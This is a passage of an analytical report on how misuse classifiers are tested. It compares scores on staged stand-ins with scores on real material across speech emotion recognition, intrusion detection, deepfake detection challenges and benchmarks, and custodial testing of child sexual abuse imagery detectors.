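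Staged data also often involves few performers. If one actor plays the bully in every scene, a classifier can score well by recognising the actor. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026) suspect a similar problem in programs that recognise emotion from speech, which routinely score above 90% on benchmarks but fail on new speakers, possibly because they have learned to recognise individual speakers. Baah-Mensah and Owusu propose testing each model twice, once on a random split of the clips and once on speakers absent from the training data.

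### Acting an emotion and living it

Role-played threats and staged quarrels depend on people performing feelings they may not have. Deschamps-Berger, Lamel and Devillers (2021), in *End-to-End Speech Emotion Recognition*, trained and tested the same model design on calls to a French medical emergency line and on scenes improvised by ten professional American actors. The model sorted clips into four emotions, where guessing gives 25%. It averaged 63% on the actors and 45.6% on the callers.

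Acting does not explain all of that gap. The recordings also differed in language and sound quality, and the actors' set included sadness and happiness where the callers' set had fear and a broad "positive" class. When the researchers kept only anger and neutral speech, the two classes in both sets, balanced accuracy was 81.1% on the actors and 76.9% on the callers. But a model trained on the actors scored only 61.9% on the callers, where guessing gives 50%. A developer who had only the actors' recordings would therefore have overestimated the model's accuracy on callers by about 19 percentage points. Deschamps-Berger and colleagues could not tell how much of this drop came from the change of language and task.

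Professional training also affects scores. In *MAJIC*, Srivastava, Bhavnani and colleagues (2026) ran an existing emotion recogniser on trained actors and on ordinary people. It was 85% accurate on the actors, whose pitch varied far more, and 65% accurate on the others. Both groups were performing on request, so the result doesn't show how accurate the recogniser would be on spontaneous emotion.

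The evidence is mixed on whether actors exaggerate and so make a test too easy. Jürgens, Grass and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of Acting Experience on Emotion Expression and Recognition in Voice*, took 80 emotional clips from German radio interviews and had actors and untrained people re-enact them. Pitch varied more in both sets of re-enactments than in the originals. Yet in the group's earlier experiments, listeners had recognised anger more often when it was acted and sadness more often when it was real. If classifiers behave like those listeners, staged threats would be too easy for them and staged distress too hard. Scripts also matter, because scripted emotion is often subtler than improvised emotion in the American actors' recordings, as *Test-Time Adaptation for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) notes.

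*AffectDF* (Mahapatra, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested fake-speech detectors, a type of misuse classifier, on fakes made from acted speech and from spontaneous speech in podcasts. The same three speech generators produced both sets of fakes. The table gives equal error rates for three of the detectors.

| Detector | Training data | Fakes of acted speech | Fakes of spontaneous speech |
|---|---|---|---|
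| ProSDD | ASVspoof 2019 | 16.5% | 29.7% |
| XLSR-Mamba | ASVspoof 2019 | 31.4% | 25.7% |
| RawNet2 | AffectDF | 19.0% | 3.6% |

ProSDD did better on acted speech than on spontaneous speech, while the other two did worse. Someone choosing between ProSDD and XLSR-Mamba on the acted test would pick ProSDD, even though it did worse than XLSR-Mamba on spontaneous speech. This is a counterexample to the usual defence of stand-ins, that they at least rank classifiers correctly. The comparison is small, with four speakers in each condition, and the two source collections differ in more than speaking style.

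### What nobody thought to include

People who make stand-ins can include only what they think of. McHugh pointed out that real internet traffic is full of harmless "crud", such as malformed fragments and sudden floods of packets from badly written software, and that some of this crud looks just like an attack. The published descriptions of the DARPA tests gave no sign that the laboratory had included any.

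The mix of attacks was also unrealistic. Scans and probes made up 64 of the laboratory's 311 attacks, although according to McHugh they were by far the most common kind in practice. The overall detection rate on this mix was therefore unlikely to match performance in the field.

Audio and video stand-ins often lack the poor recording quality and recompression found in real clips, which may pass through several apps before a classifier sees them. In one track of the 2021 ASVspoof competition, the organisers ran all the clips through formats such as MP3 and added speech from two collections that earlier competitions had not used. The winning system had an equal error rate of 0.33% on clips from the collection used in earlier competitions and 15.63% overall.

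The organisers' breakdown shows that the unfamiliar fakes did not cause this. The error rate was still only 0.60% when the genuine speech came from the familiar collection and the fakes from the new ones, but it was 23.39% when the genuine speech came from one of the new collections. The system had apparently learned what genuine speech sounded like in one set of recordings and treated other genuine speech as suspect. Leaving some kinds of harmless material out of a test set can therefore make it as misleading as leaving out some kinds of abuse.

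Simulating the physical world causes similar trouble. Another track covered replay attacks, in which an impostor plays a recording of someone's voice to a system that identifies speakers. The training data used computer-simulated rooms, while the test recordings were made in real ones. Error rates were high, and the organisers suggested this difference as a cause.

Written stand-ins probably differ from real abuse in their language. A team writing grooming messages or threats in an office tends to use its own language and spell correctly. Real senders misspell words, switch languages mid-sentence, and use substitutes such as "unalive" for "kill", which spread partly because people believed that filters blocked the ordinary word. Testers can ask moderators or police officers what they see, but differences that nobody knows about will show up only in real material.

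### When the harmless examples are too easy

If a test set has no hard negatives, a classifier can score well by relying on a crude cue. Another version of Mahoney and Chan's one-byte detector read part of the port number, which identifies the service a connection is meant for. It caught four attacks in both the simulated and the mixed traffic, but its false alarms rose from zero in the simulated traffic to 1,664 in the mixed traffic.

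The simulated background traffic varied far too little. Its connections came from 29 outside addresses, compared with 24,924 in the real traffic. Web requests named five browsers or other programs in the simulation and 807 in the real traffic. Almost anything unusual in the simulation was an attack, so a detector could do well by flagging whatever was unusual.

A misuse classifier can score too well if the harmless examples in the test are easy to tell from abuse. A program that flags every message mentioning a bank will seem good at finding scams if no harmless message in the test mentions one, just as a nudity detector can seem to detect CSAM if the harmless pictures contain no nudity. These easy negatives lower the false positive rate and raise AUC. They can also inflate recall, because testers often set the threshold to allow a fixed false positive rate. With easy negatives they can set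 it lower, so the classifier flags more of the abuse. On real traffic, the same threshold would produce too many false positives, and the operator would have to raise it.

### Abusers change after the set is fixed

A fixed test set becomes outdated as abusers get new tools. Mahapatra and colleagues took detectors trained on the 2019 ASVspoof data and tested them on newer collections. XLSR-Mamba, which did best on the 2019 test set, had an equal error rate of 0.20% on that set, 1.64% on the 2021 data, 15.54% on ASVspoof 5 and 29.78% on AffectDF. Another detector, AASIST, went from 0.83% on the 2019 data to 56.40% on AffectDF, which is worse than guessing. New generators are only part of the reason, because the later sets also contain different speakers and, in AffectDF, more emotional speech.

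Replacing the old training data with new data is not enough, because abusers can keep using old tools. When Mahapatra and colleagues trained AASIST on ASVspoof 5 instead, its error rate fell to 18.00% on AffectDF but rose to 23.16% on the 2019 fakes.

Abusers can also adapt to a particular classifier. In the DARPA data, two attacks on mail servers stood out because they skipped the greeting that opened every other mail session. The greeting had nothing to do with how the attacks worked, so an attacker who learned that a detector checked for it could add it. Testing on real data doesn't protect against this, because messages collected before a filter went live contain no attempts to get around that filter.

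### Why real does not mean representative

Every abusive example in a test set can be real and the set can still be a badly skewed sample of the target population.

The most serious bias is towards abuse that somebody has already found. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 abusive images, of which 600 are easy to recognise and 400 are hard. Its old filter flags 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, which gives a collection of 540 easy and 80 hard images. A new classifier that catches 95% of easy images and 40% of hard ones would then have a measured recall of:

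(0.95 × 540 + 0.40 × 80) / 620 = 88%

Its recall on all the abuse would be:

(0.95 × 600 + 0.40 × 400) / 1,000 = 73%

The old filter would score 100% at the same threshold, because the collection contains only images it flagged. User reports create a different bias, since they depend on somebody recognising the abuse and being willing to report it, and a groomed child may do neither.

Researchers then narrow the sample further, often for good reasons. Jürgens and colleagues chose radio clips with good sound and little background noise. Deschamps-Berger and colleagues started with 807 emergency callers and left out 322 who spoke only in a neutral tone, because neutral speech would otherwise have dominated the data. Mahoney and Chan's real traffic came from one university server behind a firewall, and they warned against generalising to other networks.

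Real data can also be harder to label. The maker of a staged example knows what it is meant to show, but nobody may be sure what a real message meant. McHugh gave the example of a probe, a request that checks whether a computer offers some service. A probe may be routine or the first step of a break-in, and it often looks the same either way. In the emergency calls, two people labelling the same speech agreed with a kappa of 0.61 for callers and only 0.35 for the agents who answered. Mahoney and Chan treated their real traffic as free of attacks even though they had found 33 suspicious web requests in it.

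Random labelling errors usually make a good classifier look worse. For example, if a classifier has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, and a tenth of the items labelled abusive are actually harmless, its measured recall would be 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 1%, or about 81%. If the labels came from a similar classifier, the errors could instead make it look better, because the two classifiers would tend to make the same mistakes.

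Real material also takes a lot of time and money to obtain, so researchers keep using it for a long time. The 2021 study used emergency calls that researchers had already described in 2005. Slang, apps and image quality can change a lot over such a period.

Public material carries the opposite risk, that the classifier was trained on it. Developers train large models on huge collections of web pages, which may include a widely shared scam message or a famous deepfake. A model's answer on such an item may come from memorization. Developers seldom publish their full training data, so an outside tester usually cannot rule this out. Stand-ins have an advantage here if testers make them after the model's training ended and keep them private, but a published set can leak into training data just as easily.

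The cleanest solution is to label a random sample of live traffic, but this is seldom practical when abuse is rare. If one item in 1,000 is abusive, labellers would have to examine about 100,000 items to find 100 abusive ones. Testers can sometimes correct a skewed sample by giving more weight to the kinds of abuse it underrepresents, but only if it contains some examples of each.

### Which way each mechanism pushes the score

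| Mechanism | Usual effect on the score | When the effect reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Production artefacts | Too high, if the training data has the same artefacts | The classifier relies on a genuine cue that the stand-ins lack |
| Acted behaviour | Either way, depending on the emotion and the classifier | No usual direction |
| Missing cases | Too high, because the omissions are often awkward ones | Testers leave out crude, repetitive abuse that is easy to catch |
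| Easy negatives | Too high, with too few false alarms | The set has far more hard negatives than real traffic does |
| Adaptation | Too high, and worse as the set ages | Abusers move to a tool that the classifier detects more easily |
| Real abuse that somebody already found | Too high | The set contains mainly cases that an earlier filter missed |
| Wrong labels on real material | Too low | The labels came from a similar classifier |
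| Test items in the training data | Too high | Rarely |

Most of these effects raise the classifier's score on stand-ins, so a high score is less trustworthy than a low one. The main exception is a set of adversarial examples, which testers design to defeat a classifier. If they keep only the prompts that got past a filter, the filter's recall on that set will be 0%, however well it handles ordinary users. Many real abusers put in much less effort and reuse the same scam message or threat until it stops working. An adversarial set can show what a determined attacker might achieve, but its score doesn't estimate recall in everyday use.

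A single test set can also overstate a classifier's performance on real abuse in some parts and understate it in others. ASVspoof 5 includes both ordinary fakes and adversarial attacks, so the average score depends partly on how many of each the organisers included. In a set with easy negatives and very hard attacks, the errors could cancel out and give the right overall figure by accident, and the tester would need some real material to find out.

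## How much do deepfake detectors lose between actors' footage and deepfakes in circulation?

Researchers can compare staged and real material more directly for deepfakes than for most kinds of misuse, because political deepfakes and celebrity face swaps are usually lawful to keep. They can gather these fakes from social media and compare a detector's score on them with its score on footage of consenting actors. Detectors usually score much lower on the gathered fakes. But fakes in circulation also tend to be newer and more heavily compressed, and they are often made with different software. Any of these factors could lower the score even if staging had no effect.

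### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

The clearest example of a consented test set is the Deepfake Detection Challenge, which Facebook (now Meta) and its partners ran from December 2019 to March 2020. Facebook made more than 100,000 fake clips from its footage of 3,426 consenting actors, but only 960 of the actors appear in the clips because time and computing power were limited.

Entrants trained their detectors on 119,154 ten-second clips and tracked their scores on a public leaderboard based on 4,000 clips of other actors. Prizes depended on a hidden set of 10,000 clips. According to Dolhansky and colleagues, half of these clips showed 260 actors who appeared in none of the earlier clips, and the other half came from the internet. The hidden set included material likely to confuse a detector, such as makeup tutorials and paintings.

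Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) reports a best score of 82.56% on the public set and 65.18% on the hidden set. Different entrants achieved these scores, so the 17-point gap is not the loss of any single detector. Selim Seferbekov, who won on the hidden set, had placed fourth on the public one.

It is also unclear what the percentages measure. The results page calls them accuracy, while Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Dataset* (2020) calls them average precision, which averages a detector's precision over different levels of recall. The second label fits poorly with the paper's own results, which give the best models an average precision of 0.753 on the internet videos alone, the harder half.

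The five winners had ranked 4th, 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th on the public leaderboard. A company that shortlisted the public top five would have kept only one of them. But 2,114 teams took part, so 37th place was still in the top 2%. Testing on the actors' clips separated strong detectors from weak ones but did not identify the best one.

Some of this reshuffling would probably have happened even without internet videos, because entrants submitted more than 35,000 models and could tune them to their public scores. The hidden set also contained alterations that the public set lacked, including dog-face and flower-crown filters.

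### Actors' clips and internet videos scored separately

Dolhansky and colleagues also scored the two halves of the hidden set separately, so the same models can be compared on both. They used log loss, the measure that decided the competition:

log loss = −(1/n) × Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Here n is the number of clips, y is 1 for a fake clip and 0 for a genuine one, and p is the model's predicted probability that the clip is fake. Lower scores are better, and a model that output 0.5 for every clip would score 0.69.

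| Team | Public rank | Log loss on actors' clips | Log loss on internet videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selim Seferbekov | 4 | 0.198 | 0.661 |
| WM | 37 | 0.179 | 0.681 |
| NTechLab | 6 | 0.170 | 0.704 |
| Eighteen Years Old | 10 | 0.188 | 0.683 |
| The Medics | 17 | 0.216 | 0.662 |

All five did well on actors they had never seen, but their log loss on the internet videos was about the same as that of constant guessing. Log loss makes this failure look worse than it was, because it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A model that gives a genuine clip a 99% chance of being fake adds 4.6 to the sum. The best models still had an AUC of 0.734 on the internet videos, so their scores separated real videos from fake ones better than chance.

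At a threshold that caught 10% of the internet fakes, 98% of the flags from Seferbekov's model were correct. At a lower threshold that caught 90% of them, only 54% were correct. If half of the internet videos were fake, the lower threshold would have flagged about 77% of the genuine ones.

Across all entries, Dolhansky and colleagues found that models with better scores on the actors' clips tended to do better on the internet videos too. Among the five winners, NTechLab had the best score on the actors' clips and the worst on the internet videos. This is weak evidence that doing well on one hurts performance on the other, because the teams won on their combined score, so a team that was weak on one half had to be strong on the other.

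This is the best available evidence on the effect of switching from actors' fakes to deepfakes in circulation. The models were the same for both. Facebook had made most of the actors' fakes with the kind of face-swap software then common for public deepfakes, and had blurred, recompressed or otherwise altered about 79% of the test clips. Newer software and poor picture quality should therefore explain less of this gap than of the gaps in later studies.

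The comparison still has a large confound, because the entrants had trained on other clips from the same production as the actors' footage, with faces that Facebook had blended into the frame in the same way. The internet videos were both real-world and unfamiliar, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

### Deepfakes that people wanted checked

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) presents a test set built entirely from material in circulation. Most of it came through TrueMedia.org, a non-profit service where people could submit a link or file to check whether it was fake. The researchers added posts from X that users had flagged as possibly manipulated. The set has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 88 websites. It covers 52 languages, but 78.7% of the speech is in English.

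Somebody had doubted every item in the set, so many of the genuine ones are hard negatives.

The researchers ran three freely available detectors for each type of media and compared the results with scores on the test sets the detectors' developers had used. They report that AUC fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. These percentages are relative to the earlier AUC, so a 48% fall from 1.00 would leave 0.52.

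| Media | Mean AUC on earlier test sets | Mean AUC on Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Relative fall from these means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 41% |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 48% |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 45% |

The audio and image figures match the scores in the paper, but the video scores give a fall of 41%, not 50%. A 50% fall from 0.93 would put the average AUC below 0.5, the score for random guessing. Percentage falls in AUC also understate the loss, because a useless detector still scores 0.5. Counting only the AUC above 0.5, the detectors lost 89% on video, 97% on audio and 92% on images.

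These figures do not measure how much detectors lose between actors' footage and deepfakes in circulation either. One of the three video detectors had earlier been tested on footage of the challenge's actors, but much of the other earlier test material showed celebrities and other public figures who had not agreed to take part.

The audio results are another reason for caution, because the speech detector AASIST did no better on AffectDF's laboratory-made fakes (an equal error rate of 56.4%) than on the circulated recordings (55.2%).

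Chandra and colleagues also looked for features associated with detectors' mistakes. The video detectors' accuracy was 31% lower on clips that mixed altered and genuine faces. Background music raised the miss rate for fake audio by 26%, even after retraining. Accuracy was 9% lower on images with captions or other text. People making staged examples could easily include these features by altering one of two faces, adding music or captioning an image. But many errors had no cause that a person could see or hear.

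### Training on real fakes

Much of the original loss came from a mismatch with the training data. Chandra and colleagues retrained the detectors on 60% of their data and tested them on the rest. The AUC of the best video detector rose from 0.63 to 0.82, and AASIST's rose from 0.43 to 0.91. Retraining on real examples would have helped only a little if real deepfakes were simply harder to detect than staged ones.

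The image detectors improved less, and the best reached only 69% accuracy. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, showed that this was partly due to poor tuning. They took one of the methods that Chandra and colleagues had tried, which adds a simple classifier to a general-purpose vision model, then adjusted settings such as the learning rate and retrained the whole vision model. This raised accuracy on the same test images from 63% to 81%. Always answering "fake" would score 61%, so the earlier version was barely better than that.

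The improved detector had trained on 1,161 images from the same collection, so this result shows what a developer can achieve with real examples from the same sites and year. It provides little evidence about stand-ins. The best version also caught more than 30% of the fakes with no false alarms on the test images, which could help a platform that wants to act without human review.

Companies that sell detectors usually have fresher and more varied training data. In December 2024 the best commercial products scored 78% on the videos, 82% on the images and 89% on the audio. The best image product was right about 99% of the images it flagged as fake, but it missed 29% of the fakes. The audio score may be too high because labellers sometimes used commercial detectors to decide whether a recording was fake.

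Chandra and colleagues estimate, without measuring it directly, that human forensic analysts would reach at least 90% accuracy. The head of the labelling team rechecked a sample of the labels and disagreed with 6.6% to 9% of them, depending on the type of media. Two analysts can agree and both be wrong, so this recheck doesn't establish accuracy. The analysts could also look up the original video or read a fact-check, while most detectors had only the file.

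One evaluation suggests how much regular retraining helps. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) tested a product of their own company, BitMind, which pays outside participants for fakes that fool current detectors and for detectors that catch them. On Deepfake-Eval-2024, the product had an AUC of 0.915 for images and 0.822 for video. Across successive versions, AUC on fakes from generators that an older version had not trained on rose from 0.842 to 0.902 for images and from 0.864 to 0.936 for video.

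### Political deepfakes and the "always fake" baseline

*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from a database of political deepfakes, posted between 2018 and September 2025. The best academic detector had an AUC of 74.8% on images and 73.7% on video. Three detectors from an American defence research programme did worse. One had an AUC of 29.8% on images, so it usually rated genuine pictures as more likely to be fake than the deepfakes.

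Judging by the published error rates, only 32 of the images and 32 of the videos were genuine, so these AUCs could easily be off by eight points or more. A program that called everything fake would be right on 86% of the images and 82% of the videos. Four of the nine commercial image tools beat that baseline, but none of the three commercial video tools did.

Chatbots that accept pictures were among the best performers. OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model, had an AUC of 96.6% on images and 85.3% on video. Lin and colleagues suggest that paid chatbots may benefit from looking up information online. A chatbot that finds a news report about a famous fake can give the right answer without detecting any sign of fakery in the picture, so it might do much worse on a new fake of a private person.

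That limits how far these results apply to other kinds of abuse. The database mainly covers American politics, and Lin and colleagues note that fraudulent or intimate deepfakes may spread through different channels. A detector for fake sexual images of schoolchildren, for example, would mostly be used on images of victims who have never been the subject of a fact-check.

### Thresholds set on one collection

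An operator has to choose a threshold, usually with whatever labelled data is available. In Lin and colleagues' test, the commercial tool Hive had the highest AUC of the three video products, at 78%, but its accuracy was 44.5% because it classified 93 of the 141 fake videos as genuine. The paper's discussion describes the opposite mistake, labelling genuine videos as fake, but its figures are consistent only with missed fakes. A lower threshold would have caught more of the fakes, but an ordinary user has no labelled examples to help choose one.

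Detectors can also flag genuine footage as fake. *CivicBench* (2026) tested detectors of generated video on footage from sources such as the White House, the US Senate and the Kremlin. With thresholds set on another dataset, the published detectors and those designed to resist attacks flagged between 10.6% and 37.0% of the genuine clips as fake.

A stricter threshold can make a detector miss most fakes. When Miyachi and Uys limited false alarms to 1% of genuine videos on Deepfake-Eval-2024, their detector caught only 24% of the fakes.

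### Staged footage can be the harder test

Actors' footage can be as hard for detectors as material from the internet. In early 2025 a US judge sent researchers at Northwestern University a video of himself chopping wood and asked for a deepfake of it. They swapped in the faces of two people who had agreed to this, and the detectors they tried didn't flag the results as fake. In the video, the camera moved and zoomed, the judge's face was often small, and the axe partly hid it.

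Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026) then built a larger set of this kind for *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*. Consenting participants filmed themselves at home on their own devices, doing simple assigned tasks such as drinking coffee or opening a closet. The researchers used five face-swap programs to make 500 fakes from the recordings. They tested 95 detectors on this set and on a sample from DF40, a standard benchmark with faces from YouTube, and recruited 100 people to judge each set.

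| Average accuracy | DF40 | Home recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Individual detectors | 61.0% | 53.7% |
| Individual people | 74.3% | 78.4% |
| Detectors combined | 86.9% | 60.7% |
| People combined | 89.0% | 92.8% |

The detectors did worse on the consented, scripted home recordings than on DF40, but people did slightly better, so the recordings were not harder in every respect. About a third of the detectors had trained on another part of DF40, which probably raised the average on that benchmark. Combining detectors helped far less on the home recordings, where many detectors failed in similar ways.

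Miyachi and Uys' image model had an AUC of 0.915 on circulated images but only 0.674 on frames from the Deepfake Detection Challenge. A separate video model, which first crops each frame to the face, reached 0.947 on the challenge's clips. Miyachi and Uys attribute the image model's lower score on the challenge to old face-swap techniques, heavy compression and the lack of cropping.

Both studies suggest that a detector's score depends more on how closely its training data resembles the test footage than on whether that footage shows actors. A detector may score low on actors' footage only because it trained on few fakes of that kind, or high because it trained on very similar clips, as the challenge's entrants did.

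### How much of the loss comes from staging?

A detector's score can fall sharply when the generator changes, even if the test contains no real abuse. For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) took 271 genuine videos of people speaking in public and used seven recent video generators to make 2,420 matching fakes. All the clips had the same length, resolution and file format, and none of the fakes had circulated online. Nine detectors trained on altered faces from YouTube averaged an AUC of 0.84 on a newer set of altered faces, but only 0.56 on these fakes.

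That is almost the same as the average of 0.55 for video on Deepfake-Eval-2024, although the detectors were different. New software alone could therefore produce a fall of that size. The DF26 generators also create the whole scene instead of changing a face, so some of the loss probably reflects this difference and not just the age of the training data.

Shykula and colleagues then retrained the best of the nine detectors on fakes from one freely available generator. Its AUC rose from 0.67 to 0.97 on fakes from Grok Imagine and from 0.77 to 0.96 on fakes from Google's Veo 3.1, neither of which it had trained on. But it did not improve on fakes from Kling 3.0, and retraining on fakes from a different generator lowered the average, so replacing old stand-ins with new ones does not guarantee a better detector. *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks* (2025) also found that older,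 varied training sets can be more useful than recent ones alone.

Compression has a less consistent effect. Despite its title, *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (2025) tested detectors on face swaps that the researchers made themselves. In the scores that Miyachi and Uys reproduce from this test, shrinking the pictures cut one leading detector's AUC from 0.86 to 0.36 but raised another detector's slightly, from 0.80 to 0.83. In *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026), detectors scored on average only 1.9 AUC points higher on high-resolution videos than on low-resolution ones, although one gained more than eight.

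A tester could separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. Let A₀ be a detector's AUC on an existing staged set. The tester would then take three more measurements:

- **A₁:** new footage of consenting people, altered with software that deceivers currently use
- **A₂:** the same clips after the tester has uploaded them to social platforms and downloaded them again
- **A₃:** fakes in circulation that deceivers made with the same software at about the same time

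The total loss is then the sum of three parts:

A₀ − A₃ = (A₀ − A₁) + (A₁ − A₂) + (A₂ − A₃)

The terms correspond roughly to new software, platform processing and the difference between staged and real fakes. The genuine clips would also need to match at each step, because AUC depends on them. The size of each term could depend on the order of the steps, since compression may affect old and new fakes differently.

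Nobody appears to have run the whole design. DF26 comes close to the first step but has no new footage of consenting people. *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection* (2025) uses two versions of the DeepSpeak dataset, both showing people talking in front of webcams. The versions contain different people and partly different generators, so researchers can use them to study newer fakes without switching to circulated material. The face-swap test covers part of the second step, but with simulated compression instead of actual uploads.

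The last step is the hardest, because the tester has to know which software produced each circulated fake. Shykula and colleagues point out that collections from the internet often lack this information. A company that hides a watermark in the videos it generates could search for them on social media, but it would miss fakes whose makers had removed the watermark.

Without that measurement, we don't know how much of the loss comes from staging. It could be a small share on Deepfake-Eval-2024, where unfamiliar software could explain most of the loss. The share may have been larger in the Deepfake Detection Challenge, because Facebook had tried to match the software and picture quality of public deepfakes, yet the winners still did little better than guessing on the internet videos.

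## How are detectors of child sexual abuse imagery tested when almost nobody may hold it?

Deepfake researchers can download the fakes they test on, but researchers working on child sexual abuse material (CSAM) usually build a detector from lawful pictures and then have to ask a police force or reporting hotline to run it on real material. In this arrangement, called custodial testing, the researchers never see the illegal images. They get back scores, and sometimes comments from the officer who ran the test.

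Some developers test their detectors without any child abuse imagery. Al-Nabki, Fidalgo and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Performance of an Adult Pornography Classifier for Child Sexual Abuse Detection*, tested one module of a European forensic tool for finding child sexual abuse material. Half of their 6,000 test images were adult pornography and half were ordinary pictures, and the module classified 74% of them correctly. This was a fair test of the module as a pornography detector, but it didn't measure how much child abuse imagery the module would find.

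### Proxy tasks and custodial testing

Coelho and colleagues add a second condition to the definition of a proxy task. The task should be lawful and related to abuse imagery, but it should also reproduce the constraints of police work. Police units often have slow computers and few labelled examples, and the images they seize differ greatly from public ones. A nudity detector that needs a million labelled pictures and the latest hardware would meet the first condition but be of little use to such a unit.

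In the protocol proposed by Coelho and colleagues, police first tell researchers which clues they rely on when they examine images. The researchers choose a proxy task, set up a public test for it, compare existing methods and try to develop a better one. They give only the final model to the police, who run the researchers' code on their own machines. Coelho and colleagues had the police run the experiments only once, to spare officers extra work with the images. A single run also keeps researchers from tuning a model to the police's test set.

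A detector's errors are hard to investigate when researchers may not view the test images. Gutfeter, Gajewska and Pacut (2024), in *Detecting sexually explicit content in the context of the child sexual abuse*, tested models on images that the public had reported to Dyżurnet, a Polish hotline. They ran the models on an isolated server and received only combined results. They assumed that some of the hotline's labels were wrong but could not look at the images to check.

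An officer with access to the images can sometimes inspect a model's results for researchers. The officer responsible for the Brazilian police set examined how Ernesto and colleagues' models grouped its images. The nudity model placed harmless pictures of girls in swimwear closer to adult pornography than it placed similar pictures of boys, a bias that an overall score would not have revealed.

### From public photographs of rooms to police images

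Coelho and colleagues' own proxy task was to recognise types of room from very few examples. Their model first learned from public photographs to judge whether two images were similar. It then received five labelled pictures of each type of room and assigned every new picture to the type it most resembled. The researchers never used abuse images to adjust the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training.

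The model correctly classified 73.5% of public photographs showing eight types of room. A Brazilian federal police agent then labelled 374 randomly chosen images from an internal police collection, which covered six of the eight types. Given five police images of each type as examples, the model classified 63.4% of the police images correctly. The drop of about ten percentage points probably understates the loss, because choosing among six types is easier than choosing among eight.

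When its examples were public photographs, the model did worse on police images than on public ones, with a balanced accuracy of 43.4% compared with an accuracy of 69.3%. The 26-point gap is only a rough guide because these are different measures. Balanced accuracy gives each type of room equal weight, and the model failed on living rooms, which it mostly took for bedrooms or children's rooms. Police officers had pointed out that bedrooms in the public photographs often had a "perfect" or "magazine-like" look.

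A developer who had only the public test would also have chosen the model that did worse on police images. An earlier model by Valois and colleagues had scored 71.6% on the public photographs, slightly more than the new model, after training on far more of them. On police images, its balanced accuracy was only 36.7%.

A model that can recognise rooms may still be poor at recognising abuse. Coelho and colleagues also tested whether the model could separate abusive from harmless images in RCPD, the Brazilian Federal Police test set. Its accuracy was 65.4%, where guessing would give 50%.

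### A real test set can mislead too

RCPD has 2,138 images. Of these, 836 show abuse, 286 are adult pornography, 508 are ordinary pictures of people, and 508 are pictures without people, such as landscapes.

Ernesto and colleagues trained their final model on part of this set. It used the outputs of seven existing models, one each for nudity, pose, objects, skin tone, and age and gender, and two for the type of scene. None of the seven had been trained on abuse images.

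| Measurement | Proxy models used | Balanced accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation images | Best combination (six) | 91.9% | 91.2% |
| Cross-validation | All seven | 90.0% | 87.5% |
| Held-out test images | Best combination (six) | 87.0% | 84.0% |

The paper's abstract gives only the 91.9%, the most favorable of the three figures. Ernesto and colleagues tried all 127 combinations of the seven models on the validation images and reported the best result. With so many attempts, that score was probably partly luck. Cross-validation, in which researchers test on each part of the data in turn after training on the others, gave 90.0% without any choice among combinations.

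The held-out images were not used to choose the combination, so 87.0% is the best estimate of how well it would do on new images from the same collection. That estimate is still uncertain because the held-out part has only about 430 images. Roughly 170 of them should be abusive, so the true recall could be anywhere from about 78% to 89%.

Ernesto and colleagues also trained a final model on features from DINO, a general-purpose image model. It reached 86.1% on the held-out images, with a slightly higher recall of 86.5%. The proxy models scored less than one point higher, which is too small a difference to mean much on a test of this size, although they led by three points in cross-validation.

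The balanced accuracy and recall imply a false positive rate of about 10% on the held-out images. If one image in ten on a seized hard drive were abusive, about half of the flagged images would be abusive. That share would fall below one in 100 on a platform where one in 1,000 uploads was abusive. The detector could therefore help an officer sort a drive but be useless for blocking uploads automatically.

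#### Why nudity alone scores 90%

Ernesto and colleagues also trained the final model on one proxy task at a time. With nudity alone, it reached a balanced accuracy of 90.5% on the validation images, almost as high as with the best combination of tasks. Pose and objects each gave 82% to 84%, but age and gender gave only 52% to 59%. Age is what separates CSAM from adult pornography, but these results could easily suggest that it hardly matters.

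The make-up of RCPD explains most of this. Because the police definition of abuse requires nudity or sexual activity, a perfect nudity detector would catch essentially all 836 abusive images. If the adult pornography were the only other material with nudity, the detector would flag 286 of the 1,302 harmless images and pass 1,016. Its balanced accuracy would be:

(836 / 836 + 1,016 / 1,302) / 2 = 89%

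This detector would not assess age, yet it would score about as well as the nudity model did. On a test containing only abuse images and adult pornography, it would score 50%. Ernesto and colleagues warn that imbalances in the set may favour nudity detection.

The pictures without people make the test even easier. A program that flagged every picture with a person in it would have a balanced accuracy of about 70%, which helps explain why an object detector does so well.

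The age model has the opposite problem, because it works only on faces. RCPD's creators report that about 10% of its images show no visible face. That figure presumably covers only pictures of people, since nearly a quarter of the set shows nobody. When the age model finds no face, it returns a blank result, whether the image shows abuse or a landscape. The police officer who examined the results found one group that was mostly abuse images in which faces were missing or hard to detect.

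#### Earlier methods on the same set

Ernesto and colleagues compare their system with earlier methods tried on RCPD. One is NuDetective, an early nudity detection tool. Macedo and colleagues, who introduced RCPD, combined a nudity model with an age estimator, and Barros and colleagues analysed how people and objects in a picture relate.

| Method | Overall score | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
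| NuDetective | 57.4% (accuracy) | 41.2% | 78.7% |
| Macedo and colleagues | 79.8% (accuracy) | 64.6% | 68.6% |
| Barros and colleagues | 74.3% (balanced accuracy) | 76.6% | Not given |
| Coelho and colleagues | 65.4% (accuracy) | 91.0% | 60.6% |
| Ernesto and colleagues, cross-validation | 90.0% (balanced accuracy) | 87.5% | 88.6% |

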